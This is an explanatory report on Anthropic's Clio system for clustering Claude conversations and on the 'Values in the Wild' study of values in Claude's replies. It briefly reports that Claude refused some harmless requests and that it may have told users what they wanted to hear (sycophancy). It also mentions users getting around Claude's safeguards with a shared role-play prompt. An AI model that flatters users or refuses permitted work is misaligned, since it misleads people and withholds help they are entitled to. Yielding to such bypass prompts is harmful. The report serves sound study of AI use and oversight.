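# Anthropic's Clio system and the "Values in the Wild" study of Claude conversations

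## How Clio turns conversations into groups and counts

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, uses a system called Clio to describe large samples of Claude conversations in aggregate. Claude models read the conversations, summarize them and sort the summaries into groups. Analysts see the names, descriptions and sizes of the groups. Anthropic announced the system on 12 December 2024 in a post, *Clio* (2024), that compared it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for in general without showing any individual's searches. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the same approach in "Values in the Wild", a study of the values Claude expresses in its replies. The name Clio is short for "Claude insights and observations", and Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

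Companies that run AI assistants hold the best evidence of how people use them, but they can hardly examine it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) give several reasons in *Clio*, the research paper behind the announcement. People share private and business matters in their chats. Reading chats all day is repetitive and sometimes distressing. Users also send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. A company that publishes its findings also gives competitors information about its customers.

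Outside researchers had public datasets such as WildChat, about a million chats that another group collected by offering free access to OpenAI's models, but these lean toward casual use. In safety tests before a model's release, testers find only what they think to look for. Anthropic also wanted to find uses nobody had thought to ask about, so Clio builds its categories from the conversations themselves.

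### From a conversation to a summary

A run starts with a random sample, usually from the consumer plans of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Analysts can draw it in two ways. If they pick conversations at random, every chat has the same chance of selection, regardless of length. They can also pick Claude's replies at random, keep the latest sampled reply from each conversation, and pass on the transcript up to that point. Longer chats are then more likely to be included, so they have more influence on the results. If analysts sample one reply in a thousand, a chat with twenty replies has about a 2% chance of selection, and a chat with two replies has about a 0.2% chance.

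Tamkin and colleagues sampled a million conversations from October 2024 to describe Claude's use in general, and about 2.3 million replies to compare languages. Uses that produce long conversations make up a larger share of a sample drawn by reply, so percentages from the two analyses are not exactly comparable. An analyst interested in one subject can also narrow the sample with a screener, a yes-or-no question that a model answers for each conversation. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic screened for conversations that had anything to do with American politics or voting.

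Clio then answers a set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, about every conversation in the sample. An ordinary program can answer some of them, such as the number of turns. For the rest, Tamkin and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model of the time. Where a facet has a fixed list of answers or a numerical scale, Clio tallies the results. For an open-ended facet ("What is the user's overall request for the assistant?"), Clio writes a short summary of each conversation and uses the summaries in the grouping stage.

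The model must keep each summary to at most two sentences, leave out names and all other proper nouns, and "assume neither good nor bad faith". For summaries of requests, the researchers supply the opening words, "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", and the model completes the sentence.

One WildChat user, for instance, wrote, "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". The user was giving a language model extra training (fine-tuning) and wanted the training to use less of the graphics processor (GPU). Clio summarized this as a request for code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption while fine-tuning a large language model. The summary leaves out the broken grammar and the name of the software function. Clio then groups and names conversations using only the summaries.

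### Clustering and naming

A separate model, all-mpnet-base-v2, turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Clio groups the embeddings with a standard algorithm, k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each conversation ends up in exactly one group, called a cluster.

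Because the embedding comes from the summary, the wording of the facet determines which conversations are placed close together. The GPU question lands near other questions about training models if the facet is the topic, but the same chat might land near a terse request for a recipe if the facet is the user's prompting style.

k-means returns k clusters whether or not the data fall into k natural groups. Tamkin and colleagues think conversations form a continuum, so the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary. Their k can run to many thousands, but they keep the exact values secret, since someone running a network of spam accounts could use them to work out how much traffic would escape notice as a cluster of its own. At Google, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *Calliope*, propose a rival system without embeddings and call Clio's route from text to numbers and back to text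 "arguably convoluted and lossy".

To name each cluster, Clio gives a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries from other clusters that are nearest its centre. The model writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, which should fit the summaries inside the cluster and distinguish them from those outside. Without the outside examples, a cluster about debugging websites and its neighbour about debugging phone apps could both be named "help with code". The model named the GPU question's cluster "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation".

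Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or come from too few separate accounts. A model prompted to act as a privacy auditor then screens the cluster descriptions, rating each from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies no one). Ratings of 1 and 2 count as private.

### The hierarchy

A large sample yields thousands of clusters, too many to read, so Clio sorts them into broader categories, and can sort those into broader ones again. It embeds the clusters' names and descriptions and uses k-means to group them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, small enough for a model to read at once. Claude proposes some broader category names for each neighbourhood. Clio also shows Claude the nearest clusters outside the neighbourhood, which helps with themes that span more than one. Claude then merges near-duplicate categories across all the neighbourhoods, assigns each cluster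 to the category that fits best, and renames each category to suit the clusters assigned to it. Clio shuffles the list of categories before each assignment so that their order does not affect the choice.

A formula sets how many categories each level should have. With n_base clusters at the bottom, n_top categories at the top and L levels in all, the ratio of each level's size to the size of the level below is

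(n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1)).

With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top-level categories and three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or 0.1, so 1,000 clusters become 100 and then 10. Adding a fourth level would make each reduction smaller, with a ratio of about 0.215 and levels of 1,000, 215, 46 and 10. These numbers are targets, and Anthropic's prompts allow the model to produce from half to one and a half times the number requested, so a level meant to have 100 categories may end up with anywhere from 50 to 150.

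The GPU question's cluster went into "Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models", and that category went into "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". An analyst learns very little from the last name, which also covers a WildChat message in which a user asked for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Tamkin and colleagues list overly broad labels among Clio's weaknesses, and in this example most of the useful detail is in the lower two levels. Analysts can see that detail by opening the categories as a tree or a map, and can colour the categories by any other facet, such as the share of chats in Spanish.

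### What a run costs

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. Nearly all of that, $45, pays for facet extraction, in which a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads and summarizes each conversation. They assume 1,000 tokens per conversation (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 300 tokens of instructions, for a total of 130 million input tokens. Summaries of 100 tokens each add 10 million output tokens. Haiku cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens, so the input cost $32.50 and the output $12.50. Naming 1,000 clusters adds $3.75, and building the hierarchy adds six cents.

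The naming figure looks too low on the paper's own assumptions. It is based on one million input tokens, or 1,000 per cluster, but 100 summaries of 100 tokens each come to 10,000 per cluster. At $3 per million tokens, the input for naming would cost about $30 and the whole run about $76. The estimate also covers only one open-ended facet, and the extraction prompt takes one question at a time, so each further question requires another pass through the transcripts. Even ten such questions would cost less than $1,000, far less than paying people to read 100,000 chats.

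### Accuracy tests

Anthropic's researchers checked the output of each stage by hand, and they also ran the pipeline on artificial chats whose topics they already knew.

Reviewers compared Claude's summaries of 200 conversations with the conversations themselves. Half were random Claude.ai chats, and half were chats that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful. Tamkin and colleagues report that 96% of the summaries were accurate, with 93% for the random chats and 98% for the flagged ones. The errors came mainly from long chats on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. That would slightly inflate counts of harmful use. With only 100 random chats, the 93% result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

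Reviewers then checked 5,904 cluster assignments in 183 clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these were only slightly misplaced, such as a stock analysis request that was put in a cluster about business case studies. The names matched the contents for 99% of the clusters from random chats and 96% of those from flagged chats, where the inaccurate names were usually too vague about the type of harm. At the higher levels of the hierarchy, 97% of the names were accurate.

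The researchers used artificial chats to look for errors that build on one another across stages, which checks of single stages can miss. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. A version of Claude trained only for helpfulness then invented narrower topics and opening messages, with length, tone and language varied at random. Claude continued each conversation, producing 19,476 chats spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered the chats unaided, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories.

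By that measure, Clio put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian. On a separate set of 19,488 chats about 18 harmful topics, it fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which probably hurt both the artificial chats and Clio's handling of them. Another cause they give is overlap between categories, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

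The artificial chats were easier for Clio to process than real ones. Each was based on a single category, while roughly 10% of real Claude.ai conversations span several topics, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Clio still puts each of those conversations in one cluster. Claude also both wrote and read the artificial chats, so a good score is weak evidence that Clio can handle the slang, sarcasm and recent news that Tamkin and colleagues expect the summarizer to misread.

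The researchers had also supplied the 20 correct categories. When Clio had to create its own, they judged the results by eye and found them mostly sensible, though Clio put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

Nearly all of these tests dealt with what a chat was about. The main exception was a 1-to-5 rating of how concerning a conversation was. Claude's ratings and the reviewers' had a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean the same ordering). The original tests did not cover facets that ask Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotions, and Anthropic warns against citing the published accuracy figures to support those facets.

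### Errors that come from the question

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups put their own questions to Clio, and in August it described the problems that arose. The results depend heavily on how a researcher words a question, and poor wording can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them (Anthropic, 2026). These errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying conversations. Anthropic's own staff reword their questions many times over several weeks to deal with this.

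Misleading answers are especially likely when Claude has to make a judgment about every conversation. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a facet about the user's attitude toward running. Claude would assign an attitude in every chat, even one where the user only wants book recommendations, reasoning that this user must dislike running because reading is a stationary activity. Similarly, a facet about what Claude did wrong yields a fault for every conversation, however minor, so someone reading the clusters would think Claude makes mistakes far more often than it does. Researchers can avoid this by allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or by first screening for chats where the question applies.

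In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, an outside study, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess how much was at stake in each user's task and included a "not applicable" option. About 34% of the 249,834 conversations had no task to assess. Without that option, Claude would have had to make up an answer for those conversations.

Cluster descriptions also tend to make conversations sound more harmful than they are. This is partly because Anthropic wrote the prompts with safety monitoring in mind. For example, when Claude proposes broader categories, it is instructed that clusters that "clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". Claude also tends to name a problem when asked to describe harms. It can describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without hedging as "overconfidence". This seems reasonable for catching abuse, where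 a false alarm mostly just requires a second look. In research, however, it biases results toward finding harm, and Anthropic strongly advises against using such clusters to measure how often a harm occurs.

Cluster sizes are rough even for neutral subjects. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and small differences in how Claude phrases its summaries can split one topic across several clusters. Clio also merges some clusters that are too small to release on their own, so a single cluster may combine distinct activities. Anthropic recommends counting with multiple-choice facets and using the open-ended clusters to see what each category contains.

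The outside groups refined their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats, because each round of rewording on Claude data would have needed another privacy review. For each facet, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those from Claude Haiku 4.5. The labels matched 56% of the time. They then reworded the questions until the match on those ten conversations reached 100%.

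That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers tested the questions on the same chats they had used to refine them. Even ten correct out of ten on new chats would be consistent with an error rate of about a quarter. After a further trial on 10,000 WildChat conversations, they extended three scales from 1–5 to 1–6 to discourage the model from defaulting to the middle value of 3. That trial checked whether the answers were spread across the options, which doesn't show whether they were correct.

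WildChat is also a poor substitute for Claude.ai data. Its users lean toward casual and creative requests, and Anthropic found that some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. In the study by a University of Oxford group, Anthropic removed the results of one facet because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before passing the results on, so they had a chance to spot odd ones, but a plausible description can still be wrong. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check their labels against the Claude.ai conversations, and they expect that a small number are mistaken.

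## What Clio found about use and misuse of Claude

Anthropic's first published results from Clio describe one million conversations on Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans between 17 and 24 October 2024. Tamkin and colleagues found that web and mobile app development was the largest category, at 10.4% of conversations. Content creation and communication came next at 9.2%, then academic research and writing (7.2%) and education and career development (7.1%). The top ten also included AI and machine learning (6.0%), cloud infrastructure (3.9%) and data analysis (3.5%). Together with app development, these technical categories make up about 24% of the sample.

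The broad categories contain thousands of smaller clusters. In some of them, users asked Claude to interpret dreams, run a tabletop role-playing game or model traffic flow.

To compare languages, the researchers used a separate sample of 2.28 million conversations from 24 October to 13 November 2024. For each cluster, they divided a language's share of the cluster by its share of the whole sample. A cluster about writing crime, thriller and mystery fiction had a ratio of 4.4 for Chinese. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than usual to discuss elder care. A high ratio doesn't mean a topic is popular, since even a tiny cluster can have one. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that a similar cluster might have a different mix of languages.

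The researchers also ran Clio on two public datasets, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the second of which contains a million conversations from a website where people compare chatbots. Coding made up 15–25% of conversations in these datasets, but the other main uses differed from those on Claude.ai. Many WildChat users wanted prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS users more often tested what the models could do or would refuse, and one large cluster consisted of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content.

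The way each dataset was collected probably explains much of this. WildChat attracted people who wanted free access, and a site for comparing chatbots attracts people who want to test them. Anyone estimating ordinary use from these datasets would overestimate how common image prompts and provocations are.

### Misuse that only shows up in groups

Clio found one large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. Writing keywords is ordinary marketing work, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but it was suspicious that so many supposedly separate users wanted the same thing. Staff with permission to read flagged conversations investigated and concluded that the accounts were automated and coordinated to produce spam. Anthropic then banned them.

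Tamkin and colleagues describe two similar cases. In one, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In the other, a few high-traffic accounts were reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations used formats that a search for matching text would have missed, but Clio grouped them because it compares meanings. Safety runs follow looser privacy rules than research runs, so staff can trace a cluster back to its accounts.

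Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems around major events, such as the October 2024 release of a Claude model that could operate a computer. Before the US elections that year, most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaign work that its rules prohibited, such as writing campaign material.

These cases show that grouping conversations can expose coordinated abuse, but its reliability is unclear because Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many accounts they removed or how many suspicious clusters proved harmless. The method is also poorly suited to rare misuse, since a single dangerous conversation won't form a cluster. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically based on clusters, because a cluster can include innocent users.

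### Checking the safety classifiers

Anthropic also runs classifiers, models that flag conversations that may break its rules. To look for the classifiers' mistakes, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations from 31 October to 13 November 2024 was, on a scale of 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Averaging over clusters smooths out disagreements about single conversations, so the correlation for individual conversations was probably weaker.

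The disagreements between Claude and the classifiers were more useful than the correlation. The researchers looked for false alarms where the classifiers flagged many conversations that Claude rated as harmless. The classifiers had flagged requests for help with résumés, possibly because résumés are full of personal details and Anthropic's rules prohibit tracking people. They had also flagged programming questions about security or networking, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

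The researchers looked for conversations the classifiers had missed in clusters with high ratings from Claude but low flag rates. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing extremely sexual and violent novels, and 31% in a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused requests that the classifiers missed.

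Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as the correct answers. If Claude and the classifiers both overlook some kind of harm, this comparison can't reveal it. It is most useful for choosing which clusters people should examine.

Clio's findings could also influence how Anthropic trained Claude. In a video interview that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in December 2024, Tamkin and colleagues said they could look for clusters where Claude often refused harmless requests. Anthropic could then hire people to write new training examples on those topics and use a model to generate more. Users' conversations would affect which topics the training data covered, but would not be included in it.

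### Later studies that used Clio

In February 2025 Anthropic launched the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. For the first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) analysed over four million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. For the main analysis, they matched one million conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database that lists nearly 20,000 tasks by occupation. Because a model can't easily choose from so many options at once, they used Clio to arrange the tasks in a tree, and Claude worked down the branches to find a match.

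Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of conversations. In 57% of conversations the user worked with Claude or learned from it, which Handa and colleagues call augmentation. In the other 43%, which they call automation, Claude did the task with little involvement from the user.

"Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?" reports that about 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. A task counted as using AI if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, which is a low bar in such a large sample. The users didn't have to work in the occupation, so a question about nutrition counts toward dietitians' tasks even if it comes from someone planning dinner.

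A year later the share of coding had hardly changed. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations. But use had become more varied. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, partly because coding was moving from the chat website to Anthropic's interface for developers. Because conversations reveal little about what happens after users close the chat, Anthropic began surveying users in April 2026 about how AI was changing their work.

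Other researchers at Anthropic used Clio to study possible harm to users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025 for chats that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. In one cluster, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude wrote complete messages and said when to send them.

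The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. This is a rate of potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. In a separate set of chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average, which is a problem for companies that train models on user approval. Sharma and colleagues also found that such chats became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed.

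### Outside studies of Claude data

Anthropic chose the questions in all of these studies and decided what to publish. Researchers told Guo, for the 2026 MIT Technology Review article *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, that AI companies release only the data they want people to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," said Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing datasets of conversations that users agreed to share. It covers 52 models from several companies, so it can show differences that a single company's report would miss. But its 24,521 conversations, collected from about 5,000 users between 2023 and 2025, are too few to study uncommon behaviour in detail, and people who agree to share their chats may use AI differently from those who don't.

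Anthropic partly addressed this objection in spring 2026, when it let three outside groups design their own studies: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic, the groups could publish unwelcome results, and it could review their work only for user privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and details that could help people break its rules.

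In their full paper, the Stanford group, Shao and colleagues, rated 56% of the tasks as consequential or high-stakes, meaning that the work affected other people, was hard to undo or could do serious damage if it went wrong. Legal and financial guidance had the highest stakes. Anthropic's summary of the study gives this as over half of Claude conversations, which is too high. About a third of the conversations contained no task to rate, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. Claude taught the user something in 67% of the conversations that Shao and colleagues assessed for learning, or about 47% of the whole sample.

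In 72% of conversations the user led and Claude assisted, while in 18% Claude worked with little or no human input. The latter share was 59% when Claude was making presentations. Handa and colleagues had earlier reported 57% rather than 72%, but the two studies defined their categories differently, so the difference doesn't show that people have taken more control.

Shao and colleagues also looked for friction, which they defined as anything that slowed the user's progress, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. The most common cause was a vague request that Claude then misinterpreted. Users actively tried to fix the problem in 79% of these cases. When they challenged Claude's reasoning, the friction led to clarification, improvement or learning 82% of the time. Users reworked Claude's output in 60% of consequential tasks but only 52% of high-stakes ones, where more of them simply asked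 for explanations. Shao and colleagues think human oversight may be weakening in the tasks where it matters most.

The Oxford and METR results are early, and neither group had published its final paper as of the start of December 2026. The Oxford group found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. But friendly users may also get warmer replies, so this doesn't establish that Claude's behaviour changed their mood. Claude also rated both sides of the conversation from the same transcript, so its impression of one could have affected its rating of the other.

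In November 2025, Anthropic estimated how much time Claude.ai saves people. It had Claude guess how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would take with and without AI, and the guesses implied a time saving of 80%. METR (2026), which is estimating how much time coding agents save, later applied the same basic method to coding transcripts and described the results as a soft upper bound on real productivity gains. One reason for caution is that people give AI tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and finishing those tasks doesn't free up any time.

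In the new study, METR compared Claude's guesses of how long tasks would take without AI with how long they actually took using different Claude models. Newer models appear to save considerably more time, but people may give them different kinds of tasks, which would make the models harder to compare. Anthropic reports that Claude's guesses correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, but it doesn't say how strongly.

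Anthropic still controlled the data. It chose groups it already knew, drew the samples, ran Clio and paid for the runs. The samples came only from consumer accounts and excluded business customers. When it reviewed the open-ended clusters, Anthropic altered or removed 1.9% of Stanford's, 3.33% of Oxford's and 1.8% of METR's. The altered or removed clusters held between about 3% and 4.3% of each study's conversations. The Oxford figure excludes the facet that Anthropic dropped because of its wording. Anthropic says it shared most evidence of misuse and withheld only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards.

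Anthropic has published the grouped data from all three studies, so other researchers can check the calculations and draw their own conclusions, but they can't check whether the samples were random or whether Claude labelled the conversations correctly. Anthropic can test some of the labels, and in a 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions it compared them with automatic records of code changes. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code contained such changes. An outside auditor with access to those records could repeat the test, but no such record exists for a user's mood or the stakes of a task. Someone outside Anthropic would have to read a sample of the conversations to check those labels.

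## How "Values in the Wild" measured the values Claude expresses

Deciding which values a reply expresses is a matter of judgment, with no automatic record to check it against. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) used Claude to make that judgment for about 300,000 conversations. The study defines a value as any consideration about what is good or important that appears to influence Claude's answer to a subjective question, even if Claude doesn't name it. For example, if a user complains that their job isn't the one they signed up for, Claude might suggest reshaping the role, which expresses "personal agency", or using it to learn new skills, which expresses "professional growth".

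### Why the researchers used conversations

Researchers often measure a model's values by giving it questionnaires written for people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), for example, tests language models with 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. It converts the probabilities of the models' answers into scores for ten basic human values, such as stimulation and hedonism, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

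Huang and colleagues doubt that a hedonism score means much for a language model, or that answers to fixed questions carry over to ordinary use. They borrow from economics the idea of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) likewise distinguishes the principles a model states when asked in general terms from the pattern of its decisions in concrete cases.

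Other research gives some support for studying values through behaviour. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews studies that found substantial gaps between stated and revealed preferences. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) asks models which values they would encourage when advising a user, then has them write the advice. It describes cases where the advice doesn't match the stated values even when the model reasons first.

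*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour less well than other models' answers about themselves did (0.24 against 0.35 on the paper's measure of fit). The paper concludes that models have a general theory of how AIs behave but little specific knowledge of themselves. It also cites studies in which stated values predicted behaviour in particular settings, so questionnaires have some use.

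### From a conversation to a list of values

Huang and colleagues started with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans between 18 and 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies in 91% of them, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus wrote the rest.

An invented conversation illustrates the next step. A user writes that their sister asks for money every month, that they can't keep paying, and that being honest with her matters to them. They ask how to tell her. Claude suggests a kind but truthful message, a fixed limit on future help, and an offer to go through the sister's budget together.

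First, Claude 3.5 Haiku rated how much subjective judgment each conversation required, on four levels:

- Level 1 has definite answers, such as the capital of France.
- Level 2 is mostly factual but allows some choice of approach, as in debugging a function.
- Level 3 depends on personal circumstances, as in planning two weeks in Italy.
- Level 4 depends entirely on personal preferences, such as whether to become a vegetarian.

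Only levels 3 and 4 went through, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44.0% of the sample. The invented conversation would pass.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values Claude had expressed, each in one to four words. Its instructions were to look for places where Claude supported the user's values, introduced new ones or redirected the request. For the invented conversation, it might list "honesty", "healthy boundaries" and "compassion".

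Using a separate prompt, the model listed only the values the user had stated outright. In this example, it should list "honesty" but not infer "financial security" from the user's worry about money. The researchers set this stricter rule to protect users' privacy, but it makes the list of users' values hard to compare with Claude's. Claude expressed at least one value in 98.6% of the subjective conversations, while users did in 45.1%.

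Another prompt was used to assign one of seven labels, from strong support to strong resistance, to how Claude responded to the user's values. "Mild support" would suit the invented conversation, since Claude works within the user's wish to be honest. Claude 3.5 Haiku also recorded the task, which here might be "advise on a family conflict about money".

After Clio dropped labels that too few conversations shared, 3,307 different Claude values remained. The researchers grouped these by meaning, much as Clio groups conversations, into 266 clusters, then grouped those into 26, and those into 5. They reviewed every cluster by hand and rewrote names that were unclear or wrong. The invented conversation would appear in the results only as one more conversation in several counts, including the count of conversations where "honesty" appeared on both sides.

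Six reviewers checked the labels on conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The filter correctly classified 97.8% of 90 conversations as objective or subjective. For 80 conversations, the reviewers accepted the list of Claude's values in 98.8% of cases, the user's values in 93.8% and the response label in 90.0%.

The 98.8% figure is 79 of 80 conversations, and the test was fairly lenient. Reviewers thought about which values they would have named, then judged whether Claude's list covered them and whether its reasoning made sense. Seeing Claude's list may have influenced them. People often disagree about which values a text expresses, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't measure how often their reviewers agreed.

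### The values Claude expressed

Practical values, such as efficiency and quality, made up 31.4% of the values the researchers counted. Epistemic values, which concern knowledge and reasoning, made up 22.2%, followed by social values (21.4%), protective values such as safety (13.9%) and personal values such as self-expression (11.1%).

The values Claude expressed most often were "helpfulness" (23.4% of the subjective conversations), "professionalism" (22.9%), "transparency" (17.4%), "clarity" (16.6%) and "thoroughness" (14.3%). Three quarters of the values, including "filial piety" and "national security", each appeared in less than 0.04% of conversations, or fewer than about 125. The value users stated most often was "authenticity" (3.8%), which came up most often when they wanted marketing content, fiction or help advancing their careers.

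Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless. Huang and colleagues match values from their list to each aim, such as "user enablement" to helpfulness, "epistemic humility" to honesty and "patient wellbeing" to harmlessness. They conclude that Claude generally behaves as intended. The matches are weak evidence for this, because a list of 3,307 values would contain matches for almost any set of aims. They also can't show how often Claude failed to express a value when it should have.

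A few rare values ran against Claude's training, and the researchers link them to users' attempts to bypass its safeguards.

The table below shows how Claude responded to users' values. The second column of figures leaves out the 35.7% of conversations where the user expressed no value. The last column shows how often Claude expressed the same value as the user.

| Claude's response | Share of subjective conversations | Share of those with a user value | Same value on both sides |
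|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% | 20.1% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% | 20.1% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 14.9% | 0.0% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% | 15.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% | 9.2% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% | 1.2% |

The paper says that Claude was supportive in nearly 45% of cases where users expressed values. That understates it, since the figure is a share of all subjective conversations. Where users did express a value, Claude supported it about 66% of the time. (This group is larger than the 45.1% above because the response prompt also counted values that users strongly implied.)

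In reframing, Claude acknowledged the user's concern but offered another way to see it. This was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships. Strong resistance occurred mostly when users wanted content that Anthropic's rules prohibit. The "strong resistance" label covered any conversation in which Claude refused a request, so it partly measures refusals.

The figures for shared values come from a second sample of 1.5 million conversations, of which 641,900 were subjective. Huang and colleagues leave open whether Claude was responding appropriately or telling users what they wanted to hear (sycophancy). Some of the overlap comes from the method, because the researchers prompted the model to look for places where Claude supported the user's values. If someone asks for clear instructions and gets them, "clarity" can count as a shared value without any flattery. The 0.0%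 for neutral acknowledgment is strange, since common values such as clarity should sometimes coincide by chance, and "Values in the Wild" doesn't explain it.

### Differences between models

The researchers also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with separate samples from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. The two Sonnet models were very similar and shared eight of their ten most common values. Opus showed strong support in 43.8% of conversations, compared with about 28% for both Sonnets. It showed strong resistance in 9.5%, compared with 3.0% for 3.5 Sonnet and 2.1% for 3.7 Sonnet.

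But people used Opus for different tasks, especially academic papers and fiction. Huang and colleagues therefore compared the models on similar tasks and concluded that Opus still expressed values more strongly, but their figures only partly support this. In creative writing, Opus gave strong support more often (58.7%, against 40.2% in the main sample and 37.2% for 3.7 Sonnet), but strong resistance was less common than in the main sample or for 3.7 Sonnet. In software development, Opus showed no resistance. Its higher overall resistance may therefore reflect what people asked it to do.

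### How the study linked values to contexts

In a simple count of values, "helpfulness" would rank near the top for almost any task, including relationship advice. To find the values that are unusually common in a particular task, the researchers compared each count with the number they would expect if values and tasks were unrelated. The entries in this table are invented counts of how often each value appeared.

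| Expressed value | Relationship advice | Other tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy boundaries | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Helpfulness | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| All other values | 410 | 8,490 | 8,900 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Relationship advice accounts for 5% of the total, so by chance it should contain 5% of the 100 mentions of "healthy boundaries", or 5. It contains 40. The adjusted Pearson residual, a statistic used with chi-square tests, expresses this gap relative to the variation that chance would produce:

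r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p_row) × (1 − p_column))

O is the observed count and E is the expected count. The two p terms are the row's and column's shares of the total, here 0.01 and 0.05. The residual is 35 / √(5 × 0.99 × 0.95), or about 16.1. "Helpfulness" is more common in relationship advice, with 50 mentions, but that is the number expected, so its residual is zero.

With thousands of values to test, some large residuals would turn up by chance, so the researchers used a standard correction (Bonferroni) that raised the threshold for significance to 4.33.

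In the real data, "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" were typical of relationship advice, and "human agency" was typical of discussions of technology ethics. Claude disproportionately expressed "historical accuracy" when analysing controversial events, with a residual of 24.55. When users valued "deception", Claude tended to respond with "ethical integrity", "harm prevention" and "honesty".

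Huang and colleagues treat a larger residual as a sign of a stronger link, but residuals also grow with the amount of data. If every number in the invented table were ten times larger, the proportions would stay the same, but the residual for "healthy boundaries" would rise from 16 to 51. Residuals are therefore good evidence that a link exists, but unreliable for comparing the strength of two links.

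### What an expressed value can tell us

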